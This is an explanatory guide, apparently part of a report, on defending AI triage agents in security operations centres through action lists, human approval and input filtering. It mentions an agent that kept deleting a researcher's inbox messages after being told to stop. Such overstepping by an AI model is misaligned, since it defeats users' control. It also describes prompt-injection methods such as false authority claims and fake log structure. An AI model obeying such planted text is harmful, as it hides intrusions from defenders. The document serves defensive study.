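The agencies recommend dividing an agent system into roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries between them. In a SOC, the Reader would read alerts and logs but could not change anything. The Orchestrator would plan the investigation, and the Actuator would hold the credentials for making changes. An attacker's text would then reach the Reader first, where it can do the least direct damage.

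The separation fails if the Reader passes on whole paragraphs, since they can contain instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which the model that reads untrusted data has no tools and returns only a tightly constrained answer, such as yes or no. A Reader built this way might return a verdict and a record number. But the Orchestrator can then no longer follow up on an odd detail that fits none of the permitted answers.

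Read access can also be too broad or too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends read-only access as the default, but points out that an agent can disclose anything it can read. The same work reports a deployment in which agents with too little visibility made decisions from partial information. A triage agent that can't see the device register will probably make more mistakes, even if no attacker is involved.

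#### Credentials and the agent's own rights

An attacker can do little with a stolen token that works for only ten minutes and one task. The agencies therefore call for credentials that the system issues only when an agent needs them for a high-impact action. In a sponsored article in SC Media, the security firm Sophos describes a stronger version in which the agent never holds the credential. The agent names a tool and supplies the input values, and a separate program makes the call. Sophos found no single project that provides all of this, so a team would have to put the parts together.

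These measures help against theft, but a manipulated agent can still request and receive a new token as part of its normal work. Stopping a compromised agent requires both ending its task and cancelling its tokens. OpenAI notes that tokens may remain valid after a task ends, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way.

The agent must not be able to change its own rights, even indirectly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts any service that will act for an agent as one of the agent's powers, so an agent without administrator rights may still be able to make a change through a helper program that has them. NVIDIA's red team altered some agents' memory and instruction files by telling the agents to use their ordinary file-editing tools. A triage agent should therefore be unable to edit its own instructions, its list of permitted actions or the settings that govern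 its account.

#### Exclusions that expire and limits on actions

OpenAI recommends granting authority temporarily rather than permanently, and the same approach suits exclusions. Suppose the triage agent proposes to exclude the illustrative organisation's "noisy" server, which raises 40 alerts a day, and a tired analyst approves. A permanent exclusion would hide 14,600 alerts in a year, whereas one that expires after seven days would hide 280. The SIEM can keep counting the hidden alerts so that whoever renews the exclusion sees how many there were. Many intrusions can still happen within a week, so even temporary exclusions need approval.

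Limits on the number of actions address a different failure, in which the AI acts far more often than it should. The illustrative organisation's AI closes 75 alerts an hour on average, so a limit of 150 would stop it from emptying the queue after a fault or a takeover, but would not prevent a single wrong closure. Attackers can also exploit a limit. If the AI may isolate only five laptops, an attacker can provoke five needless isolations before attacking a sixth machine. Reaching the limit should therefore alert a person, and any further requests should go to that person instead of being dropped.

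### A closed action list, step by step

An agent that writes its own commands could turn one manipulated sentence into almost any change on a machine. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, remove that possibility by having the model choose from a closed action list. Suppose that someone is guessing passwords on a server:

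1. The manager, which is the central server of their SIEM, groups the related events into one incident. It gives the model the severity, the suspected attack method and an extract from the log with sensitive details removed.
2. The model returns an analysis and names an intent, such as "block IP", with one argument, the address to block. It does not write a command.
3. Software on the manager checks that the intent is on the list. The list has six entries: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the manager holds as a template.
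4. The software checks the argument against a pattern for its type. An address must have the form of an internet address, so a stray command in its place would fail.
5. A template for the machine's operating system produces the command, with the argument filled in.
6. The software scans the finished command. It must use a permitted program and contain no special characters that could start a second command.
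7. A small program on the affected machine carries it out, and the manager records the command, the model's reasons and the result.

The system also filters the model's input, but the list should limit the damage when the filter misses something. An attacker can then influence which action the model picks and which target it names, but not the form of the command.

This design still leaves an attacker room to do damage. A pattern can confirm that an address is well formed, but not that it belongs to an attacker, so a manipulated model could propose blocking the server that collects the logs. "Kill process" could stop a sensor, and "delete file" could permanently destroy evidence. A team that adopts this design should apply the two questions to each entry and add a list of machines, processes and accounts that no action may touch.

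### What the live test found

Koutidis and colleagues tested the system on three simulated attacks, feeding 54 alerts into a SIEM with one registered computer. The reverse shell in the second row is a connection that a compromised machine opens to an intruder, who can then send it commands.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Expected response | What the model proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password guessing | 26 | Block the attacker's address | 36 blocks, all of the right address |
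| Reverse shell | 14 | Kill the malicious process | 1 kill order, with the wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | Disable the account | 4 address blocks |

The model did well on password guessing, even on an alert with an injected instruction. For the reverse shell, it took its target from the wrong field of the alert. For the misused account, it picked the most prominent item in the log, an address. Blocking that address would have left the account working, so the intruder could have returned from another.

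Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system limited the effects of both kinds of error, but they inferred part of this rather than observing it, because the system was in manual mode. All 41 proposals waited for a person's approval, and the system dispatched none of them. According to the paper, the argument check would have rejected the wrong kill order. The four address blocks were well formed and on the list of permitted actions, so they would presumably have gone ahead in automatic mode. The list usefully limited the error to a permitted action, but the response was still wrong.

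The paper's threat model also assumes that nobody has compromised the AI model. The checks run in separate software, so they should hold against a tampered model, but the test did not include one.

### Choosing to do nothing

The table also shows that the model proposed no action for at least 13 of the 14 reverse-shell alerts and at least 10 of the 14 account alerts. The paper does not explain why. One possible cause is the waiting period that the system imposes between actions on the same target, and nothing suggests that injected text was responsible. But Koutidis and colleagues analyse only wrong targets and wrong actions, so their analysis does not cover missing actions.

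A closed list can block a bad request, but it has no effect when the model makes no request. In the test, this meant that an alert got no response but stayed open. If the surrounding software had treated "no action proposed" as "harmless", at least 23 of the 54 alerts would have closed without anyone reading them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the general design the action-selector pattern and say that it makes an agent immune to prompt injection. That immunity depends on the model never seeing untrusted data, as when it turns a user's request into one of several fixed commands. A triage agent has to read untrusted data to do its job, so it would not have this immunity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also mention calendar entries with hidden text telling an assistant to take no action, which is very close to what an intruder would want from a SOC.

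Another of their designs gives each file to a separate model, so that a malicious file can affect only its own treatment. In a SOC, this prevents one poisoned log line from closing every alert in the queue. It does not protect the alert about the attack itself, which may be the only one the intruder cares about.

The team can narrow the gap by making closure an explicit action on the list. Every alert stays open until the AI sends a valid request to close it, and the software rejects requests to close protected kinds of alerts. If no valid request arrives within 15 minutes, the alert goes to a person, like any other alert without a verdict. To hide an attack, the AI would then have to send a request that the software can check and record.

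A manipulated model's request to close a routine alert looks exactly like a correct one, because whether it is correct depends on what happened on the network. The list, the credentials and the rate limits cannot verify that. They restrict how many routine alerts the AI can close and of what kind, but someone else has to check whether its verdicts were right.

### Flexibility and upkeep

A closed list limits an LLM's ability to handle cases nobody planned for, which is much of the reason for using one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this design for a file assistant and find that most of the work moves into writing the fixed commands, while the assistant mostly loses its ability to search loosely. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment. To install a patch or restore an earlier configuration, the team must add to the list or hand the job to a person.

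The list also needs maintenance. Five fixed actions on three operating systems make 15 templates. If the illustrative organisation tests each template every three months and a test takes half an hour, testing takes 30 hours a year, which is little compared with the ten hours a day needed to read protected alerts. Changes in the tools are harder to plan for. OpenAI warns that an update can add write access to a read-only connection, so someone has to review each update before the agent can use what it adds.

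Tight limits can also create risks. OpenAI cautions that controls that make legitimate work difficult may push people towards less governed tools. An analyst who finds that the approved agent can't do what she needs may paste the logs into a public chatbot, where none of these controls apply. The team should therefore track refused requests and add an action to the list when people keep needing it and it passes both questions.

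## Placing human approval on the actions that matter

A human checkpoint blocks an action until a named person approves it. When the illustrative organisation sorted the AI's permissions, it put four kinds of action behind a checkpoint: disabling an account, adding an exclusion, editing a detection rule and closing a protected alert. Engineers can largely prevent the AI from bypassing these checkpoints. It is harder to ensure that people read the requests before approving them, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

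### What a checkpoint consists of

Telling an AI to ask for approval does not ensure that it will. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The software that enforces the AI's other limits therefore also has to hold every request of the types the designers have listed until a person approves it, even if the AI rates the request as harmless.

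Such a list can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so an approver who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse. In a SOC, an AI could ask for three narrow exclusions on three different days, each reasonable alone, which together leave one server almost unmonitored. Each request therefore has to show its combined effect with earlier actions.

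Here is one request at the illustrative organisation, with invented details.

| Part of the request | What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Exclude one file server from the rule for mass file changes | The command that the software will run |
| Scope | One server and one rule; three earlier exclusions already cover this server | The SIEM's settings |
| Expiry | Seven days after approval | The designers |
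| Raw evidence | Yesterday's 40 alerts, with the original log lines | The SIEM |
| The AI's account | "A nightly backup job sets off this rule" | The primary AI, marked as unverified |
| If nobody answers | Refused after 24 hours | The designers |

The software reads the action from the command itself because an AI could describe one change and submit another. For the same reason, the approval lapses if any detail changes afterwards. But most people learn too little from a bare command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, users had switched the prompts off, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts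 should also show whether the action is reversible.

The approver sees the AI's explanation beside the original records because a manipulated AI may give a false but persuasive explanation. The AI developer Anthropic dealt with the same problem when it built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Human approvers, however, usually need some explanation. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues had browser software take a screenshot of each page the agent looked up, so analysts could check its claims without repeating the search.

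The approver answers through a channel that the AI can't write to, such as a separate application that requires her hardware key. If she replied in a chat that the AI reads, an attacker's text could pass for her approval. Models misjudge consent even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that a reviewing model had failed to block, and in most cases the model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said earlier for permission. For example, it took a request to tidy up a set of code changes as permission for the agent to overwrite the shared history.

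If nobody answers an approval request, the software applies a default chosen by its designers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want agents to stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. When the request is to add an exclusion, change a rule or close a protected alert, the safe default is to change nothing and let the alerts continue.

Refusals also need follow-up. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Claude Code's automatic review hands decisions back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A SOC could set a similar threshold and raise an alert about the AI when it reaches that threshold.

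### Whether people catch bad requests

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. In the most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, including one that saw verdicts from Microsoft's triage agent for reported emails and one that worked without AI. Each analyst sorted a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. In every queue, Bono changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email to "harmless" and attached a plausible explanation.

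Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed that email 46 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for those without AI. Correct verdicts on harmless emails helped analysts recognise 86 per cent of those emails, against 65 per cent without AI. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the two groups did about equally badly.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that people gain little from reviewing emails the agent has judged harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. This is reasonable if the agent makes only occasional, accidental mistakes, but if an attacker controls the verdicts, it removes the only person who might notice. The 17 per cent figure suggests having analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's, at least for protected alerts, though the trial did not test this. The comparison of 46 with 17 per cent also mixes the effect of the verdict with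 that of the queue order, because the analysts with AI saw the emails it called malicious first and reached the altered one among those it called harmless. A third group worked through the emails in the same order without seeing any verdicts, but this comparison leaves that group out. The trial also used a test queue rather than a live network.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, gives the idea some support. The pathologists made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice, then gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not change how often they made this switch, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

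People have done much worse with the permission prompts of AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts; the company had earlier reported 93 per cent. Most of the prompts probably deserved approval, so the company also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

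Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so having a person check the commands it allowed would have added very little. Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and none of them worked in a SOC. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

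The information on the approval screen can also affect what people approve. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each about office tasks, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the requests that broke instructions. The figure was 43.3 per cent when the screen showed the exact details of the action, 32.5 per cent when it also showed the original instructions and a full log, and 24.2 per cent when it stated the combined consequence and linked it to the supporting events.

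Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain and could be zero. Volunteers with the best screen took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and they refused 14 per cent of the legitimate requests instead of 8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they still approved seven of 30 bad requests, the same number as with the plain log. In a separate test, the software that finds the consequences missed about one violation in ten, so the screen would not show the approver those consequences.

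People who can refuse actions in advance do not always do so. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A SOC that already knows its AI should never delete logs should therefore set that rule to "never", as the illustrative organisation did, rather than leave the decision to a tired analyst at night.

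Anthropic's much lower figure may partly reflect how rare the bad requests were, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. Its testers saw only one in a whole session, whereas bad requests made up half of the decisions for Hossain's volunteers and more than a third for Yan's participants. A SOC is probably closer to Anthropic's case, because months may pass between malicious requests.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four that did not tested experts on tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had about 60 per cent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. But Bono's subjects, who were professionals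 doing familiar work, still missed nearly half of the emails that the AI had wrongly cleared.

Refusing a request should also take no more clicks than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A form that requires a written reason only for refusals will push busy people towards approving.

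Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. As these practitioners hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks being missed because people rely on the model. Earlier research links large numbers of false alarms to overload and burnout, known as alert fatigue, although the paper cites one study in which practitioners did not consider false alarms a main problem.

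Interviews can't show how often analysts approve something they should refuse. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested a manipulated chatbot that gave wrong security advice. Participants' trust in it varied with how well they knew the task and how confident they were in their own judgement, but 15 participants are too few for a useful error rate. No one appears to have published a measurement of approvals in a working SOC.

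### Two approvers, and requests to delete logs

The team can require two people to approve the most damaging actions. If each analyst misses a bad request 46 per cent of the time, as in Bono's trial, and their errors are independent, both would miss it 21 per cent of the time. In practice, they read the same screen and explanation, so their mistakes will often coincide. The team can reduce this overlap by hiding each analyst's answer from the other and having one of them start from the raw records.

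A second approver also protects against a dishonest colleague or a stolen account. For the same reason, nobody should approve a change they asked for.

For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend human approval in addition to agreement among several AI agents. They do not ask for a second human approver, but one is probably worth requiring for a short list of actions that hide many alerts at once or can't be undone, because one piece of injected text may compromise several agents built on the same model. At the illustrative organisation, the list covers stopping sensors on a group of machines, excluding more than ten machines, shortening the time that logs are kept and changing the checkpoints. It applies to requests from people as well as from the AI.

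The illustrative organisation never lets its triage agent delete logs, but other agents, scripts and administrators can still request deletions. It holds those requests for a person to review, as the agencies advise. Deletions warrant review because they can destroy the evidence that they were mistakes. Waiting for review also takes little extra storage. A day's logs take up 100 GB, so delaying their deletion by a week means storing 100 GB for seven extra days.

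Logs sometimes have to be deleted, because privacy rules may set a deadline for erasing personal data and a full disk can block new records. The organisation can handle both by having ordinary software delete old logs on a schedule that people set in advance. People then need to review only requests to delete something earlier than scheduled, which should be rare.

### When attackers move faster than approval

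Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike sells automated protection and measured intrusions that it observed itself, so the figures may not represent attacks in general.

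The agencies want no agent to carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. Some people in the industry disagree and conclude that defenders can't wait for approval. David Mytton, chief executive of the security firm Arcjet, argues in SC Media that defence must run at the speed of the attack. He cites the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an AI agent took more than 17,000 actions over several days. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours. This example is a good argument for letting AI read and search quickly, which needs no approval anyway, but weaker support for letting it take systems offline.

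The 27-second case doesn't settle the dispute, because automated containment can also be too slow. Suppose detection and triage take 15 minutes and an analyst needs ten more to approve an isolation. The organisation then contains the intruder after 25 minutes, just before the average breakout. Without the approval step, containment takes 15 minutes, which is well before the average breakout but still far too late for the fastest one.

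Acting quickly on a false alarm also does harm. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm on a test network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker spread through the network for two hours while simulated employees did their work. An automated defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It received penalty points for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine it made unavailable itself. Five people with experience of log analysis did the same job as the automated defenders.

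| Defender, with simulated employees at work | Attacker on a direct path | Attacker exploring widely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five people (three and two) | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Best automated defender | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Nobody acts | 2,883 | 10,875 |

Against the direct attacker, the best automated defender limited the attack's damage slightly better than the people did (1,655 points against 2,141). But it caused about five times as much disruption, partly because it acted on false alerts set off by employees' ordinary work. Doing nothing resulted in about half as much total harm. Against the attacker who explored widely, doing nothing was the worst of the three options, so some automated containment was better than none.

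Five people are a very small sample, and the scoring penalized downtime heavily. The automated defenders had learned by trial and error in a simulator and were not language models. They had no command for reconnecting a machine, so every false containment kept adding to the penalty until the run ended. Containments that expired automatically would have reduced that penalty, although nobody tested this.

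This suggests a compromise in which the AI can contain a threat before anyone approves it, the containment expires automatically, and any action that reduces visibility needs human approval beforehand. Breakout times are not a reason to hurry an exclusion or a rule change. If the noisy server's exclusion waits overnight, the AI has some more alerts to read. Rare emergencies, such as a faulty sensor crashing machines, can go to the person on call.

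At the illustrative organisation, the AI can isolate up to five laptops an hour without waiting for approval. Isolation leaves the sensor's own connection open, so the SOC can still watch the machine. Switching a laptop off would stop its telemetry, so the AI needs human approval to do that. After 60 minutes, ordinary software reconnects an isolated laptop unless an analyst extends the isolation.

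Suppose the AI isolates ten laptops a day for up to an hour each, and eight of those are false alarms. People then lose at most eight hours of work a day, which is tolerable. Mistakenly isolating a server that 500 people depend on for an hour could lose 500 hours of work, so isolating a server needs human approval even though it is reversible. The AI may still block a single suspicious connection to that server while it waits for approval. Isolating the same laptop a second time within a day also needs approval, because an attacker could otherwise keep someone offline by setting off the same alert every hour.

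Expiry has a weakness, since an intruder can wait out the hour. The software therefore notifies an analyst when the isolation starts and again 15 minutes before it ends, and the alert stays open after the laptop reconnects. Outside working hours, the organisation can let the isolation run until morning, because few people need their laptops overnight. Whether this compromise is safer than requiring human approval for every containment depends on how often the AI is wrong and how quickly someone checks the alert, so a team should measure both on its own network before relying on the expiry.

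### The cost of someone to answer

Suppose the illustrative organisation's approvers receive 30 requests a day for exclusions, rule changes, disabled accounts and longer isolations. At five minutes each, these add 2.5 hours of work to the ten hours for protected alerts. Five minutes is much longer than the half-minute Hossain's volunteers took, because an approver in a SOC should open the original records.

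Keeping someone available to answer approval requests takes much more staff time than answering them. A week has 168 hours, so one seat staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. If answering requests were their only job, they would be idle nine-tenths of the time.

The illustrative organisation already needs about 43 hours of analyst work a day for escalated and protected alerts, so it probably has somebody on duty at night who can answer requests between alerts. For a smaller team that works office hours, the five extra salaries could exceed what the AI saves. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, 20 of the 30 come outside an eight-hour day. Such a team can let every request that would reduce visibility wait until morning, at little risk, and use an on-call phone for the few other requests that can't.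 It would have to accept a slower response to attacks on its servers at night, or pay an outside firm to watch the servers.

People also review requests less carefully when they receive too many. Thirty requests over three shifts is ten per analyst, well below the 50 or more after which Anthropic's testers caught hardly anything. A team that requires approval for every minor change may lose more through inattention than it gains in control. When requests pile up, moving routine actions to "alone" or "never" is better than asking people to approve faster.

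### Planting bad requests

A team can't tell from an approval rate whether an approver is careful or clicks "yes" every time (rubber-stamping). If one of the week's 210 requests is malicious, a perfect approver still approves 99.5 per cent of them. The team can learn more by planting requests that a careful person would refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers.

Ordinary software inserts the planted request without involving the AI and ensures that approving it changes nothing. The request might plausibly propose excluding the payroll server from a malware rule, with raw records that contradict the explanation attributed to the AI. After the approver answers, the software tells her it was a test and shows her the record she should have noticed. Two planted requests a week take ten minutes of approvers' time.

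Ten planted requests are usually enough to reveal a serious problem. If the team investigates whenever approvers miss three or more of the ten, approvers who normally catch 90 per cent will trigger an investigation by bad luck about 7 per cent of the time. If approvers catch only half, the test will miss the problem about 5 per cent of the time. At two planted requests a week, the test takes five weeks. Judging each of five approvers separately would take about half a year, so the test works better for checking the approval process as a whole than for judging individuals.

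The planted requests need to vary in difficulty. If they are all obvious, approvers will learn to spot the tests and may still miss a harmful change spread over several requests. The team should also track decision times and how many legitimate requests approvers refuse, since an approver can pass every test by refusing everything. If most answers arrive within a few seconds, nobody is opening the log lines, and the team should cut the number of requests or improve the approval screen before it blames the analysts.

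## Cleaning the data before the model reads it

Checkpoints protect only the actions that must pass through them. The illustrative organisation's AI still closes 1,740 routine alerts a day without approval, and an intruder can influence those verdicts through the data the AI reads. An input filter is software, or a second model, that removes, masks or blocks suspect content before the primary AI reads it. In tests, filters have stopped many injected instructions, but they are much less effective against believable false information written by an attacker.

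### One log line, step by step

Suppose a visitor sends the organisation's web shop a request containing a database attack. Browsers normally give their name and version in the user-agent string, but this visitor has used it to claim that the security team approved the request as a test, and he has encoded part of the claim. The server logs the request in one line, and a SIEM rule raises an alert. Ordinary software first copies the untouched line to a separate store that the AI can't alter, then starts cleaning a working copy:

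1. The software splits the line into fields, such as the time, the visitor's address, the requested page, the server's status code and the user-agent string.
2. It caps the length of each field. The user-agent string has 900 characters, so the software keeps the first 300 and notes how many it cut.
3. It normalises the characters by replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets and deleting invisible ones.
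4. It decodes text in common encodings, such as Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It then repeats the earlier checks on the result.
5. It masks wording that looks like an order to an AI, putting a neutral marker in its place.
6. It labels each field with its origin. The server wrote the time and the status code, while the visitor wrote the page request and the user-agent string.
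7. A second model reads the labelled fields and decides whether any of them tries to instruct an AI. If so, the alert goes to a person.
8. The primary AI reads the rest. It must choose one of three verdicts (harmless, suspicious or malicious) and name the fields it relied on.

The visitor's claim would probably survive all of these cleaning steps. Once decoded, it is a statement that contains no instructions, so the masking rules have nothing to match. Only the label shows that a stranger wrote it.

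The first six steps need no language model when an alert arrives. A team can still use one to write the parsers, the programs that split log lines into fields. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) describes a system that does this in advance, so text in a new log line can't inject anything into the parsing. Text in the sample lines could still influence the model when it writes the parser. Some lines will fit no parser, and an attacker can create such lines on purpose, so the software should flag them instead of dropping them.

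*Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends using labels to mark off everything a client supplied and to tell the model that this material is data. Its design also keeps the raw text away from the software that links related events.

Length caps guard against overload. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) tested a cap with a failed login whose username contained an instruction and a lot of random text. Their SIEM's rules caught and cleaned the entry before any model read it. They also point to the outside threat-intelligence feeds that many SIEMs use to look up suspicious addresses, a source teams may forget. An attacker can submit a description containing injected text to a public feed, so these descriptions need the same cleaning as log lines.

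### How much the simple defences help

Pandey and Bhujang measured what several of these steps add. They tested 48 conditions, combining four kinds of injected text, four levels of defence and three tasks. Each condition had 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and every malicious entry had injected text in a field that an outsider writes. Depending on the task, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, gave a verdict on each entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

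At the lowest level of defence, the model received the fields as plain text. At the next level, it received each field wrapped in a label, with an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted data. The other two levels kept the labels and added either keyword masking or a fixed choice of answers, but not both.

Injected text that directly ordered the model to ignore earlier instructions never produced a harmless verdict, and neither did orders that imitated encoded data. False claims of authority did work, such as a note that appears to come from a SOC administrator. So did imitations of the log's own structure, which make the entry seem to end with a harmless verdict.

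| Task and injected text | No defence | Labels | Labels and masking | Labels and fixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Verdict, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
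| Response, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The percentages show how often the injected text worked. The average falls at every level, but not every row does. When the model gave verdicts, labels alone cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68 to 15 per cent, but adding a fixed choice of answers raised it to 33 per cent. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the difference between 15 and 22 per cent could be chance, but the difference between 15 and 33 probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model inclined to defer to a claimed authority is more easily pushed into answering "harmless" when it has few answers to choose from, though they did not test this. A team therefore can't assume that each added step makes its filter safer.

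The average also makes the defences look better than they are, because it includes the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker has no reason to use. For the two kinds that did work, the average falls from about 51 per cent without defences to about 24 per cent with labels and fixed answers.

Summaries did worst. Without defences, imitated structure corrupted nearly all of them, but none explicitly described the activity as harmless, so software that searched for such a statement would have missed every failure.

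These results are a warning about defences, not a forecast for any particular SOC. The logs were synthetic, and the attacker never saw the model's answers or tried again. The model, GPT-4o mini, was also weak at triage. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tested triage with no injected text, it classified 75 per cent of alerts correctly, against 98 per cent for GPT-5 and 96 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

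Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection, to see whether it could stand in for a real model. It predicted that direct orders would make 92 per cent of attacks look harmless when there were no defences. None of these orders worked on the real model. A team should therefore test its filter on the model it runs, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes that model.

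### Screening with a second model

Fixed rules match patterns, so they miss instructions worded in unfamiliar ways, while a language model can judge what the text means. Gazani and colleagues compared the two by planting 20 prompt injections in alerts about events such as a cleared audit log. Their fixed rules caught three. Their model-based check, which used NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for putting checks around a language model, caught 18. One of the two it missed told the AI to misuse its tools, and the other overrode the AI's instructions.

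The test used only 20 texts, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. The test also gives no false-alarm rate. The filter used the primary AI's own model, Google's open model Gemma 3, to check the input, so text that fools the model may well get past the check too.

Koutidis and colleagues ran a larger test of the same software, with 200 hostile texts in log format and 1,000 harmless log lines. They first asked a model without the filter whether each text was an injection, then repeated the test with the filter.

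| | Bare model | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (hostile texts caught) | 25.0% | 94.5% |
| False alarms | 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median time per text | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The improvement is large. The bare model recognised only 25.0 per cent of the hostile texts, but the other 75 per cent would not necessarily have succeeded as attacks. The texts came from three general jailbreak benchmarks, which are collections of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. Such requests would be out of place in a server log. An intruder who wants an alert closed would write something that fits the log, perhaps that a nightly backup caused the alert, and the test doesn't show how often the filter would catch that.

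It may also understate the false alarms. The harmless lines were ordinary records from Linux, Windows and web servers, but a triage filter reads alerts, which contain far more text that resembles an attack. The two studies also don't independently confirm each other, because Koutidis and Kekatos worked on both.

Most of the added delay comes from extra calls to the model. A text that passes needs three calls, one to check the input, one to answer and one to check the answer. Koutidis and colleagues tried two ways of saving time. Fixed rules in front of the filter caught all 50 texts that they had disguised with look-alike letters, encodings and similar methods, and flagged no harmless lines. But they had written the rules to undo exactly those disguises, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The rules raised overall recall only to 95.0 per cent and barely changed the delay.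 A small model that passed only suspicious texts on to the full filter cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0 per cent. Recall recovered when the full filter also checked everything the small model had cleared, but this took more calls than running the system without the small model.

Commercial filters did much worse on attacks written to look like log entries. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) hid 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs, many of them as repair advice that cited an invented procedure. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 and Google's caught none. An open-source classifier also caught one, but raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of an agent's searches. The filters recognised the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Timestamps and service names seem to make a malicious instruction look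 like routine operations. Pasquini's false diagnoses, which commercial detectors also missed, seem to have worked in a similar way.

The gap between 94.5 per cent and almost nothing is probably due as much to the choice of attack texts as to the filters. A buyer who sees a high detection rate should therefore ask which attack texts the filter was tested on.

### Tests on newer models

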